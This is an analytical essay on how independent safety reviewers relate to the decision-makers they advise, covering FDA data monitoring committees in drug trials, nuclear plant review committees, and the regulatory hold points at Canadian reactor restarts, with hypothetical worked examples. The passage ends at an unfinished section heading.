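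When a committee recommends a change because serious events are more common on the drug, the sponsor must determine whether it has to report the finding to FDA, even if it ignores the recommendation. If it concludes that the drug may have caused an increase in serious, unexpected events, it must report that to FDA and to all the investigators. FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, including those about harms that aren't serious, but doesn't require this.

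Ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, usually see only blinded data. Each can act on a DMC's recommendation for the sites it oversees, provided it learns of the recommendation. The 2006 guidance allows for recommendations to reach ethics committees directly or through the sponsor or investigators. Neither FDA document sets out a way for a DMC to appeal a sponsor's decision directly to the agency.

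### Boundaries agreed in advance

Even an honest committee can be misled by checking the results too often. By convention, a trial counts as positive if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the drug does nothing. This threshold corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, where the z-score is the observed difference divided by the difference that chance would typically produce. If the committee checks the results once, at the end, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of producing a positive result. If it checks five times, at evenly spaced points, and stops the first time z passes 1.96, that chance rises to about 14 percent.

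Sponsors therefore agree on stricter limits with the committee before the first look. A common set, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, uses z-scores of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 for five equally spaced looks, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. The limit at look k is 2.04 times the square root of 5/k.

The rule is simpler when the result is a count of deaths. In a hypothetical heart drug trial with equal groups, the committee looks at the data after every 100 deaths, and the trial ends at 500. If the drug does nothing and deaths are fairly rare, each death is equally likely to fall in either group. The z-score is then the difference between the two death counts divided by the square root of their sum.

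| Look | Deaths so far | Limit for z | Chance of such a difference at this look alone, if the drug does nothing | Smallest difference that passes (drug v placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 27 v 73 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.12% | 77 v 123 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 127 v 173 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 177 v 223 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 227 v 273 |

In every row the difference is 46 deaths, so the O'Brien-Fleming rule here is to stop the trial if, at any look, the placebo group has 46 more deaths than the drug group. That surplus is convincing after 500 deaths and would be much stronger evidence after 100. If the committee looked only once, at the end, it would need a surplus of 44. The four early looks therefore raise the surplus needed at the end by only two deaths, which is one reason sponsors like these limits.

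### A second look at the heart drug

At the second interim analysis, 86 people on the drug and 114 on placebo have died, a difference of 28 that gives a z-score of 1.98. With the ordinary threshold of 1.96, the committee would stop the trial and announce that the drug saves lives.

The limit at this look is a surplus of 46 deaths, so the committee does not recommend stopping for benefit. This is hard on the members, because a surplus of 28 deaths is large and the result almost exactly matches the one-quarter cut in deaths that the sponsor hoped for when it planned the trial. But a drug with no effect would produce a surplus this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20, and early estimates tend to change. Without a limit agreed in advance, each member would have to decide during the meeting how much evidence is enough, with the names of the dead participants in front of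 them.

The committee then reviews harms and finds 31 serious bleeds on the drug and 12 on placebo, a z of 2.90. The sponsor, which cannot see this split, knows only the combined total, and 43 bleeds among several thousand older people seems unremarkable.

The committee should still be careful, because it is looking at many kinds of harm at once. If the tables cover 40 unrelated kinds and the drug causes none of them, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one will pass the 5 percent threshold. But the members have reason to take the bleeding seriously here, because the drug thins the blood and 22 of the 31 people who bled on it had a history of stomach ulcers.

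A statistical boundary for benefit guides only the decision whether to stop a trial early for benefit, and FDA expects the committee to use its own judgment even then. The committee may advise continuing after the boundary is crossed if, for example, a new safety concern has made the balance of benefit and risk unclear. It is riskier for the sponsor to stop for benefit before the boundary is reached, because the chance of a false positive is no longer held to 5 percent and the result may be hard to interpret.

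The members recommend excluding people with a history of ulcers, stopping the drug in any already enrolled, and telling all participants about the risk of bleeding. They give the sponsor the number of bleeds in each group but not the number of deaths.

The sponsor accepts the new warning. It rejects the other changes, because a fifth of the people it enrols have had ulcers, and losing them would delay the trial by a year. It offers to test participants for anaemia every month instead.

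The sponsor is entitled to do this, and it may be right, since a monthly test might catch most bleeds early. But it made the choice knowing the cost of a delay and without seeing the data on deaths, so it could not weigh the drug's benefit to people with ulcers against the harm. The committee could, and its advice reflected both. The members can ask to meet the sponsor, repeat their advice in writing or resign. The sponsor must still consider whether it has to report the bleeding to FDA, which can put the trial on hold.

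Suppose the trial goes on and the effect fades. At the fourth look there have been 196 deaths on the drug and 204 on placebo, a surplus of 8. To succeed, the drug would need a surplus of at least 38 among the last 100 deaths, with no more than 31 on the drug and at least 69 on placebo. Even if the drug cut deaths by a quarter, the chance of that would be about 1 percent. The committee can recommend stopping for futility, meaning that the trial has almost no prospect of success. Stopping for futility can't produce a false claim that the drug works, but it can cause a useful drug to be abandoned, and the committee has to consider that error too.

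### What FDA's draft would change

FDA still listed its 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees as final in early September 2026. It wrote the 2024 draft partly because the committees' work had grown. By then sponsors were using committees in smaller trials and in early trials of treatments for serious diseases, and some had one committee oversee every trial of a drug.

| Matter | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
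|---|---|---|
| Early trials | Need for an independent committee "infrequent" | Recognises that sponsors now use them in serious diseases |
| Ongoing financial ties | None with the sponsor | None with the sponsor or its direct competitors |
| People with strong views on the treatment | May not be the best choice | Usually not appropriate |
| Sponsor staff in the closed session | Discouraged; if they attend, the committee should be able to meet alone | Members and the presenting statistician only |
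| Statistician who prepares unblinded data | Preferably external; the trial's own statistician possible with safeguards | External to both the sponsor and the committee |
| Changes to the design planned in advance | No separate body | The committee or a separate "adaptation committee" may recommend them |
| Final decision | Sponsor | Sponsor |

Most of these changes make the committee more separate from the sponsor, and none gives it more power. The draft also says the charter should state that members have no role in redesigning the trial after they have seen unblinded data, for the same reason that the sponsor is kept blind. A committee that knew the drug was failing on one measure could, with good intentions, suggest another and ruin the trial.

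The draft omits a passage from the 2006 guidance in which FDA wrote that independence lies "on a continuum" and that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, since the sponsor generally selects the members, sets their task and pays them. The older text was more candid than the draft, which still has the sponsor establish the committee but describes members as independent once they have no role in the trial and no significant ties.

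### The international guideline

Most large trials run in several countries, so sponsors also follow the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. ICH first finalized the third revision in January 2025 as *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) and adopted an updated text in June 2026. The European Medicines Agency issued its own edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a month later.

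The revision agrees with FDA on the committee's powers. ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a glossary entry from a professional association for trial staff, defines it as a committee that "may be established by the sponsor", so the definition does not require sponsors to set one up. The committee assesses the trial's progress, the safety data and the most important measures of benefit at intervals, and recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

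The revision covers data handling in more detail. *Data Governance* (Bregnhoj, 2025), a presentation published by the European agency, describes a new section under which investigators and sponsors should have suitable processes for key decisions, including unblinding and the committee's activities. They should document these processes and keep them in proportion to the importance of the data. An inspector could then ask for a record of who had access to the unblinded tables and when.

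The revision is guidance in the United States too. According to the CRC Toolkit, a website for clinical research staff, FDA published it on 9 September 2025 and the underlying regulations did not change.

### Members the sponsor chooses and pays

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines independence strictly: committee members should be "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial", and no person or institution involved in it should unfairly influence them, directly or indirectly. The committee for the I'M WOMAN trial, which tests tranexamic acid for preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, comes close to meeting this definition on paper. The trial's protocol, *Tranexamic acid by the intramuscular or intravenous route*, describes the committee as independent of the sponsor, the investigators, the steering committee, the regulators, the ethics committees and the participants'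 care.

The second half of the definition is harder to meet when the sponsor picks the members. The fee for serving on one committee is probably a smaller problem than the choice of members, because it is the same whether they recommend stopping or continuing, although a trial that continues has more meetings. FDA recommends experienced members, for good reasons, but these are people whom sponsors have invited before. A physician who has stopped two trials on thin evidence might stop being invited, even if nobody decided to punish her. Barring ties to direct competitors doesn't prevent this, because the next invitation may come from a company that sells something else.

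One reply to this criticism is that members are often senior people in their field who would not want to be known for having missed a dangerous drug. Another is that the charter binds the sponsor as well as the committee, and FDA can read it before the trial begins. After the trial, the agency may ask for the closed minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

These restraints protect the trial's result better than they protect its participants. A sponsor that wants FDA approval has a strong reason not to peek at the comparison or push the committee into stopping early, because either could make FDA doubt its figures and put the whole trial at risk. It has less reason to accept an unwelcome safety recommendation, because overruling the committee does not damage the figures.

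Reputation also works as a check only if people can learn how the committee performed. The committee's closed minutes stay secret while the trial runs, and FDA's guidance doesn't ask anyone to publish them afterwards. Few people would learn that a committee had missed something, or that the sponsor had ignored its good advice. FDA may request the minutes but doesn't have to, and it gets access too late to help anyone injured in the meantime.

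Charters help most with problems the parties can foresee, as with the limits for stopping early. No charter covered the bleeding in the heart trial. Constellation's nuclear plants had a 24-hour rule that sent disagreements to more senior people, but FDA's guidance has no equivalent for a sponsor that rejects its committee's advice. A charter could easily include one, requiring the sponsor to send the committee's recommendation and its own written reasons for refusing to FDA and the ethics committees within a few days, leaving out any results that would unblind the investigators. The sponsor would still decide, but people with the power to stop the trial would know about the disagreement in time to act on it.

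## The reactor operator's own review committees

When an American reactor stops at a power plateau during startup, employees of the operator or its contractors decide whether it may continue. The operator also keeps committees that review safety questions for as long as the plant runs. Managers can overrule any of these committees.

### From a test result to a signature

In their 2013 startup guide, NRC staff ask for two checks at a plateau. The test team reviews the results and confirms whether testing can move to the next power level. At each hold point, people designated by the operator also approve the results. The operator could give both jobs to largely the same people. For pressurized-water reactors, the staff ask for at least three hold points, at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power. In boiling-water reactors, the other main American design, the hold points depend on the flow of cooling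 water as well as on power.

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, the newest large reactors in the United States, use a design called the AP1000. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), a checklist for the agency's inspectors, shows how a test result moves through the operator's organization. One of the tests covers the neutron detectors outside the reactor core. Operators use these detectors to see how power is spread along the core's height, because fuel can overheat if too much power is in one place. Engineers calibrate them against instruments inside the core, which produce a three-dimensional map of its power.

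Before the test, engineers write a procedure with acceptance criteria, which are the limits the readings must meet. The companies that designed the plant help set the criteria. The operator's operations managers review every procedure, and a safety review committee must also approve it if the plant's licensing documents require that. The NRC wants to see approved procedures about 60 days before the crew uses them.

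During the test, the crew initials the steps as it completes them and collects the raw data for the analysts. If a result falls outside the acceptance criteria, the operator may have to change the plant's design, ask the manufacturer to evaluate the difference, or restrict how the plant runs. The engineering department then signs to confirm that the equipment met its design requirements.

The results normally go to a committee of three: the plant superintendent, the site manager of the company that supplied the reactor, and the site manager of the architect-engineer, the firm responsible for the wider plant design. Each may send a deputy. Operators have often promised a further review by their quality department or another independent group. NRC inspectors watch at least four startup tests per unit and check the records, but the operator does not have to delay a test if an inspector is late.

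These three managers know the plant better than any outsider. They also represent the three firms with the most to gain from an on-time startup, and one of them is judging a reactor that his employer sold. The inspectors' guidance includes a warning that results that are each within expectations may together show something unexpected. A committee that checks results one at a time against their limits can miss this.

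According to the guide, NRC staff also want the operator to raise power in an "orderly and expeditious" way, and regard a long delay as a possible sign of poor management or a basic design fault. A manager who holds the reactor at 50 percent power for six weeks may therefore have to explain the delay to the regulator as well as to shareholders. Operators have typically allowed at least three months for startup testing, and the staff want a justification for a much shorter schedule.

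### The plant operations review committee

The plant operations review committee (PORC) advises the plant manager on nuclear safety. NRC's *Administrative Controls* gives the mid-1990s rules for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The plant manager appointed nine members from the station's staff, including the chair. Together they needed experience in operations, engineering, maintenance, instruments, planning, radiation safety, chemistry and the study of past events. The committee met at least once a month. Five members made a quorum, and at most two of the voters could be alternates.

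Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's 2013 manual required less. The company's committees needed at least five members, and three made a quorum. Up to a third of the voters could be alternates, so the chair, one regular member and one alternate could give the committee's advice on a change to a safety system.

The committee reviewed proposed tests, experiments and modifications that affected nuclear safety. It also reviewed proposed changes to the technical specifications, the operating rules attached to a plant's licence, before the company sent them to the NRC. It investigated violations of those specifications and reviewed events that the plant had to report. For proposed changes, it also had to state in writing whether the company needed a licence amendment, so the plant's own staff gave the first opinion on whether the regulator had to approve a change.

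The list did not include the results of completed tests. Under these rules the committee would see a startup test before the crew ran it but might not see the results. It could still see them if the manager or the chair of the offsite board asked for a special review, if an abnormal result became a reportable event, or if the committee used its general duty to look for hazards in plant operations. An operator that wants its PORC to approve each plateau has to write that into the startup procedures.

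The plant manager could also shorten the committee's list by designating whole classes of procedures for review by individual "qualified reviewers". Two knowledgeable members of staff could approve a temporary change to a procedure if it kept the procedure's intent. For important procedures, one of the two had to hold an active senior reactor operator's licence. The committee or a qualified reviewer then had up to 14 days to review the change. Both shortcuts are sensible, since correcting a valve number shouldn't require a five-person meeting. But a startup crew could finish its work at one plateau and move to the next before that review took place.

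The main advantage of a committee of insiders is that it can meet the same afternoon. Its members also know the plant, including which pump has always run hot and which instrument to distrust. The drawback is that most of them are advising their own boss. At Constellation, the plant general manager ran operations, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. Engineering and training reported separately to the site vice president, so an engineer on the committee could say no a little more comfortably than a chemist could.

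### When the committee and the manager disagree

When a committee at Constellation disagreed with the plant general manager, the manager still made the decision, but the committee had to send written notice within 24 hours to the site vice president, who was the manager's superior, and the chair of the offsite review board.

After receiving the notice, the site vice president could give the manager an order. The board's chair, who also received it, could ask the committee for a special review or raise the matter with the chief nuclear officer, whom the board advised, but could not give the manager an order. The rule did not require work to wait for either of them.

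In a hypothetical case, a new reactor is at its 50 percent power plateau. The operator tracks the heat output at the hottest spot in the fuel, on a scale where the safety limit is 100.

| Power | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 22 | 5% high |
| 50% | 42 | 47 | 12% high |
| 75% | 63 | 71 to 75 (estimate) | 12 to 19% high |
| 100% | 84 | 94 to 106 (estimate) | 12 to 26% high |

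Both measurements are far below the limit, so the tests have passed. The lower estimates assume that the difference stays at 12 percent. The higher ones assume it keeps growing by 7 percentage points at each plateau, in which case the reactor would exceed the limit before reaching full power.

The committee recommends staying at 50 percent until the engineers can explain the difference. The plant manager wants to go to 75 percent. He points out that the reactor would be safe at that level under either assumption, and that a third measurement would show which assumption is right.

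He and the committee both have good arguments. The committee's members no longer trust the model that produced the predictions, and the estimate of 75 comes from extending a line through two points. If the relationship is not linear, a measurement at 75 percent would be a risky way to find out.

The committee finishes its notice at six in the evening, well within the 24 hours. The manager has already told the control room to start raising power. The site vice president reads the notice at seven the next morning, when the reactor is at 70 percent. He can order it back down, but most people find it harder to reverse a decision than to make one.

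The rule ensures that someone outside the plant learns of a disagreement. For most of a PORC's business, a day's delay in telling the vice president does no harm, because a disputed modification takes weeks to install. A power increase takes only hours, so at a plateau the plant should notify the vice president of any disagreement before raising power, and hold the reactor there until the vice president answers.

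At Constellation, five senior staff who objected to a power increase had a right to send a letter, but disputes with the quality department went up through the managers on both sides until somebody resolved them. If a quality inspector objected to a weld, for example, the site managers tried to resolve the dispute first, followed by the fleet's head of quality and the site vice president, then the chief nuclear officer, and finally the president of the company.

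There is some reason for the difference. An inspector usually checks whether work meets a written requirement, and someone who rereads the requirement can correct a mistake. The committee gives its judgment about safety to the manager responsible for the plant, and a company may not want to blur that responsibility. This would justify leaving the final decision with the manager, but not letting him act on it before anyone else has heard the committee's objection.

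### The offsite review board

Constellation's offsite board, the Nuclear Safety Review Board, was meant to have the plants reviewed by qualified people who were "free from the pressures of plant operations". The chief nuclear officer appointed the chair, and the chair appointed at least four others. A board of five could include at most two members from the plant. At any meeting, only a minority of the quorum could hold direct responsibility for running any of the company's reactors.

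This made the board more independent than a PORC, but its members could still be company employees, for example at headquarters, and the officer they advised was also responsible for keeping the plants running. The chair was supposed to bring in consultants when the board needed expert advice.

The board mostly reviewed what had already happened. It examined investigations of events, followed audit results, and assessed each site's quality programme at least every two years. At a new plant, it had to be working at least a year before the first fuel loading.

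The board could not have controlled each plateau under its normal rules, because it had to meet only once every six months. If a startup takes three months and the board meets exactly every six months, there is an even chance that no meeting will fall between the start and end of testing.

The operator could call extra meetings, or the board could send a subcommittee. But someone would have to assemble a quorum of people with other jobs, give them the test results, and wait while they read them, three times in three months. If the board moved to the site to solve this, its members would hear from the startup crew what each day of delay cost, and would soon be under the pressures the board was set up to avoid.

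A board of this kind is more useful before and after the startup than during it. Beforehand, when nobody is waiting for an answer, it could review the criteria for leaving each plateau. Afterwards it could check whether the managers had followed them. NRC inspectors of AP1000 startups already look for something like this later check. If the offsite committee has audited a test package, they check that the record includes its comments and that the operator has corrected the faults it found.

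### Safety engineers outside the production chain

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor's core melted, the NRC added a third kind of reviewer, the independent safety engineering group. *Operational Review* (1981), an NRC guide for the staff who assess licence applications, describes a group of at least five engineers who worked on site full time and had no other duties. They reported to a senior technical official away from the plant, who could not be in the chain of management for power production. A company with several plants could have slightly smaller groups on site if it did some of the work centrally.

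The engineers studied operating experience from their own plant and others, watched operations and maintenance, and looked for human errors. They reported to management at least once a month. Their work was separate from the reviews by the plant's staff and by the company's independent reviewers, so a plant that met the guide had three layers of review.

Under this arrangement, the engineers had daily access to the plant but did not answer to anyone whose job was to produce electricity. Neither of the other bodies had both that access and that independence. An engineer on site would notice if the crew repeated a test three times before it passed, while a board reading the final report in another city might never find out.

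The group was still advisory, and its members could be junior. NRC staff asked for an engineering degree and two to four years of experience, including at least one in nuclear work. Someone with that background may be excellent at finding patterns in maintenance records but still lose an argument with a shift supervisor who has run reactors for 20 years.

By 2013 the requirement was far from universal. In a single sentence, Constellation's manual required the group only at reactors whose own safety analysis reports included that commitment.

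| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Minimum meetings | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORC, Limerick, mid-1990s | Nine plant staff | Plant manager | Monthly | Plant manager |
| PORC, Constellation, 2013 | At least five | Plant general manager | Monthly | Plant general manager |
| Offsite board, Constellation, 2013 | At least five, a minority from the plant | Chief nuclear officer appoints the chair, who appoints the rest | Every six months | Chief nuclear officer |
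| Safety engineering group, NRC guide, 1981 | At least five full-time engineers | The operator | Works on site daily; reports monthly | Senior management away from the plant |

### Slow damage at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio that had been running for more than 20 years, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through the lid's structural steel, which was more than 15 centimetres thick. In one place, only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure.

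Constellation's list of duties helps to show why damage like this is hard for a review committee to catch. For most items on the list, the committee reviews a document, such as a proposal for a test or modification or a report of a violation. A leak that nobody has recognized as dangerous produces no such document. It falls only under the committee's general duty to look for hazards in the plant's operation, which has no deadline and no form to fill in.

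The members' familiarity with the plant may also work against them. One stated purpose of Constellation's reviews was to detect trends that a day-to-day observer might miss, but PORC members are day-to-day observers. People who have seen the same white deposits on the same equipment for years tend to regard them as a cleaning problem. The safety engineering group was better suited to this kind of hazard because its members had time to compare their plant with others.

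Deciding whether to proceed is easier at a startup plateau than at full power. The power increase has paused, the results are new, and somebody has to sign before it resumes. Once the reactor reaches full power there are no more plateaus, so a committee has to choose when to ask whether the plant is still safe.

### Who can change the rules

Limerick's committee rules were in its technical specifications, which form part of the licence, so the operator could not change the committee's size or quorum without the NRC's approval. Operators later moved many such rules into their quality manuals, which they can revise more freely. For example, the operator of Oyster Creek and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island applied to the NRC to delete the review and audit requirements from both plants' specifications, including a separate process for independent safety review. It argued that its PORCs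 already carried out independent safety reviews and were an adequate replacement.

That argument uses "independent" in its weakest sense, because the members of a PORC work at the plant. Exelon's *Quality Assurance Topical Report* (2005), the manual for a large fleet of reactors, records that the requirements specific to Limerick's PORC and offsite board were deleted. Many operators now write one manual for several plants. The *Quality Assurance Program Manual* (2021), for instance, covers Davis-Besse, Perry and Beaver Valley.

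With a common manual, staff who move between plants work under the same rules, and a lesson from one site reaches the others in a single revision. But a single revision can also weaken the review committees at every plant.

In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed loosening the rules for offsite boards in a bulletin titled *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*. Operators would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee. In two later phases, they would reduce its work to what they needed to meet the corporate oversight standard set by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry funds to evaluate its own plants. The stated aim was to get an accurate picture of each plant's performance more efficiently, with operators free to plan and target the committee's work.

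The proposal has some merit, because a board that must review a fixed list of documents twice a year may spend its two days on paperwork others have already checked and learn little about the plant. The same people would probably be more useful visiting a troubled plant four times and a good one once.

A company can make its review board's work more flexible without removing the licence requirement to have a board. Without that requirement, the NRC has no licence condition to enforce if the company lets its board lapse. An industry evaluator might object, but its standards are not law. A board is also likely to be least welcome, and easiest to call inefficient, at a company whose plants are doing badly. A better amendment would have kept the duty to have a board and the limit on members from the plant, but dropped the fixed list of topics.

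The trade association could not change anyone's licence, so each operator would have had to make the change for itself. The association's summary of the bulletin does not include the number of operators that did.

Rules in a quality manual have some protection from being weakened. As the NRC explains, in 1995 an operator could change its quality programme without prior approval only if the change did not reduce the commitments that the agency had accepted. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned that year to allow a broader range of changes without approval. Operators may now also adopt an alternative that the NRC has already approved, if the reasons for the approval apply to their own plant, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Reports Concerning the Revised Basis for QA Programs*. The same test of reduced commitments appears in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR (the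 online edition of US federal regulations).

The operator is the first to judge whether a change reduces its commitments. It might argue that even a cut from nine members to five is an improvement if the five are better qualified. At Constellation, the PORC had to review any change that the company judged to be a reduction, so the committee could end up advising the plant manager on a proposal to weaken the committee itself.

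Constellation Energy Generation is restoring the same Three Mile Island reactor under the name Crane Clean Energy Center. It put a new quality programme for the restoration work into effect on 17 October 2024 and sent the NRC a copy seven weeks later, "for informational purposes only". Gullott (2024) argued in the covering letter, *Decommissioning Quality Assurance Program*, that the new programme needed no prior approval because it contained all the applicable requirements of the existing one and added more. If that is correct, the delay did no harm, but if the NRC had disagreed, its objection would have come after people on site had been following the new rules for seven weeks.

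## Hold points set by nuclear regulators

As a US reactor rises to full power, the NRC normally lets the operator authorize each move to the next power plateau, and sends inspectors to check how it reached that decision. In Canada and France, the reactor must stop at certain points until the regulator consents. Much of the daily work is the same in both systems, since the regulator's staff read test results and inspect the plant. But if the regulator has doubts that the operator doesn't share, a US reactor may already be at the higher power, while a Canadian or French one is still held at the lower power.

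### How the NRC inspects an operator's decision

The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), Inspection Procedure 72600, covers the 25 percent plateau of a pressurized-water reactor. Inspectors begin with the test results, closely examining six tests, including a shutdown from outside the control room and the loss of outside electricity. For four others, such as vibration monitoring, they verify only that the operator has evaluated the results.

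They then review the operator's authorization to raise power, which involves five checks.

1. All testing at the plateau is complete. Inspectors compare the test plans with the results. An operator may leave out a required test only if the NRC's reactor licensing office has authorized this in writing.

2. The operator has evaluated and resolved every anomaly. The resolution has to leave the plant meeting its design requirements, so an explanation alone may not be enough.

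3. The limits for the next level are in force. Some technical specifications, such as limits on how evenly power is spread through the core, apply only above a certain power. A reactor can therefore comply with every rule at 25 percent and break one at 50.

4. The operator has surveyed the core and the plant. The survey includes the distribution of neutrons, the balance between the heat the core produces and the heat the water carries away, and any leaks from the pressurized system.

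5. The operator has extrapolated the results and compared them with the predictions before deciding to go on. Inspectors concentrate on the core limits, such as the heat produced per foot of fuel rod.

A small error in measuring power deserves attention even at low power, because it can grow as power rises. Control room staff monitor the reactor's power with neutron detectors, which engineers calibrate against the heat balance. Suppose the detectors read 25 percent and the heat balance gives 27. The reactor is in no danger at that level, but if the detectors stay wrong by the same proportion as power rises, the true power will be 81 percent when they read 75 and 108 percent when they read 100.

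Inspectors do not sign a release after the five checks, and the procedure does not require the operator to wait for a set period. If inspectors find a gap, they can raise it with the plant's managers, and in a serious case the agency can order a shutdown. If nobody at the agency uses these powers, the startup proceeds.

In a hypothetical case, a crew finishes its tests at 25 percent power on a Thursday. A bearing on one of the coolant pumps has vibrated more than predicted, and the engineers blame a loose sensor. The managers accept this on Friday and raise power on Saturday. On Monday an NRC inspector reads the file and notices that nobody tightened the sensor and repeated the test to confirm the explanation. The managers would probably listen to her, since operators don't want a violation during a startup, but the pump has already run for two days at higher power with a possible bearing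 fault. If the regulator had to consent to each power increase, the reactor would still be at 25 percent on Monday, provided that the regulator's staff had read that page of the file.

The NRC's arrangement has advantages. The operator knows the plant best and is legally responsible for it, and it can't defend a bad decision by pointing to the regulator's approval. Inspectors who haven't approved anything have no decision to protect when they later look for mistakes. The agency also doesn't need staff on call overnight to release a reactor from a hold point. These are good reasons to trust an operator with a familiar kind of plant, but they are weaker for a new design, because the operator's predictions are then least reliable and a mistake at one plateau can affect the next.

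### Where the NRC does hold the gate

The NRC does require its own consent in some situations, such as when a new reactor has a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Under 10 CFR 52.103(g), the operator may not load fuel, which marks the start of operation, until the agency finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 went through this step. After the finding, the operator decides when to move from one power plateau to the next.

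The NRC has also written holds into some licences for power uprates, in which an existing reactor gets permission to run above its original maximum power. The operator stops at an intermediate power level, sends its measurements to the agency and waits for a set review period. If the agency doesn't object in that time, the operator may raise power. This is a weaker check than requiring the agency's consent, but it is stronger than inspection alone because the operator can't go further until the agency has had time to review the measurements.

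When a plant is shut down for a long time over safety problems, a panel of NRC officials may oversee it, and the operator needs the agency's agreement to restart. Davis-Besse remained shut under this arrangement for about two years after workers found a hole in its reactor vessel lid.

Regulators set all these hold points because the plant was unusual in some way, such as being new, running at higher power or having a bad record. In an ordinary startup, the plant does not need the regulator's approval to go past a power plateau.

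### Canada's four consents

The Canadian hold points apply to reactors returning to service after refurbishment, a rebuild of around three years in which crews replace fuel channels and other worn parts. According to the CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*, they are in force at Darlington and Bruce, the two Ontario stations now refurbishing reactors.

Each of the four holds comes just before a step that adds risk. Until the operator loads fuel, the core can't overheat. In the guaranteed shutdown state, safeguards prevent the chain reaction from starting by accident. Below 1 percent of full power the reactor makes little heat, and up to 35 percent it makes much less than it was designed for. There are no regulatory holds above 35 percent. The operator also has its own, more numerous "restart control hold points". Once the reactor is running steadily at full power, the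 operator must report the work done between 35 and 100 percent.

The Commission, the panel at the head of CNSC, set the conditions for the holds when it renewed Darlington's licence after a hearing in 2015. It delegated consent to one official, the Executive Vice-President and Chief Regulatory Operations Officer, who decides at each hold, without a Commission vote, whether the operator has met those conditions.

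Before Unit 2, the first refurbished Darlington reactor, restarted, CNSC (2019) described the process. For each hold, the necessary systems must be available and tested, the required analyses complete, and the operating procedures checked to make sure they work. There must also be enough qualified staff. The NRC's five checks at a plateau do not cover staffing or training.

Ontario Power Generation had made 627 commitments to improve the whole station, 72 of which had to be complete before Unit 2 could restart. By January 2019 it had finished 38 of those 72. CNSC staff had inspected the refurbishment 23 times since 2016 and estimated the total effort of checking it at about 4,500 days. If these are one person's working days, they amount to about 20 years of work.

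The operator sends a draft of its completion document before the planned release date, supplies evidence as each piece of work finishes, and then sends a final version that accounts for any open items. Staff planned to make their recommendation at least seven working days before the operator's requested date for removing the hold. Once the operator has met all prerequisites, the official consents in writing and gives reasons.

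Canada also uses hold points during reactor construction. At the new plant next to the Darlington station, the operator needed consent before installing the reactor building's foundation. A delay at that point costs less than breaking up the concrete later. Jammal (2026) gave consent on 30 March 2026, five days after the request, in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*.

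### The letters for Darlington Units 1 and 4

The official publishes each consent as a letter to the operator. Ramzi Jammal held the post when Darlington's Units 1 and 4 restarted. His deputy signed once in his place, consenting to fuel loading at Unit 1 as the acting official (Owen-Whitred, 2024, *Darlington NGS*).

| Reactor | Hold | Request | Staff assessment | Consent | Days from request to consent |
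|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Loading fuel | 25 April 2024 | 28 April | 29 April | 4 |
| Unit 1 | Leaving guaranteed shutdown | 6 September 2024 | 12 September | 12 September | 6 |
| Unit 1 | Exceeding 1 percent | 7 October 2024 | 10 October | 10 October | 3 |
| Unit 1 | Exceeding 35 percent | 11 November 2024 | 14 November | 14 November (date of the assessment; the published letter has none) | 3 |
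| Unit 4 | Loading fuel | 22 August 2025 | 28 August | 28 August | 6 |
| Unit 4 | Leaving guaranteed shutdown | 17 January 2026 | 19 January | 19 January | 2 |
| Unit 4 | Exceeding 1 percent | 12 February 2026 | 16 February | 16 February | 4 |
| Unit 4 | Exceeding 35 percent | 4 March 2026 | 7 March | 7 March | 3 |

Most of the letters are short. *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (Jammal, 2024) restates the request, reports the staff's conclusion that the operator had met every prerequisite, and gives consent, all in two paragraphs. *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (Jammal, 2024) uses nearly the same words at 1 percent, as do three of the letters for Unit 4, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (Jammal, 2025), *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (Jammal,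 2026) and *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (Jammal, 2026). The letters cite the staff assessment by title and date but do not detail its findings.

The holds did little to slow the restarts. From the first request to the last consent, Unit 1 took 203 days and Unit 4 took 197. Waiting for consent took up 16 of those days for Unit 1 and 15 for Unit 4, about 8 percent each. Even that overstates the delay, because the operator could do other work while it waited, and at the last hold the reactor could already run at up to 35 percent power.

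CNSC staff also seem to have fitted their work to the operator's schedule. Five of the consents for Darlington and Bruce since 2020 have weekend dates, including the last one for Unit 4. This is sensible, because making a plant wait until Monday for a signature gives the industry an argument for abolishing the hold, but it also means that officials are working to a timetable the operator sets.

### What the dates at Unit 2 show

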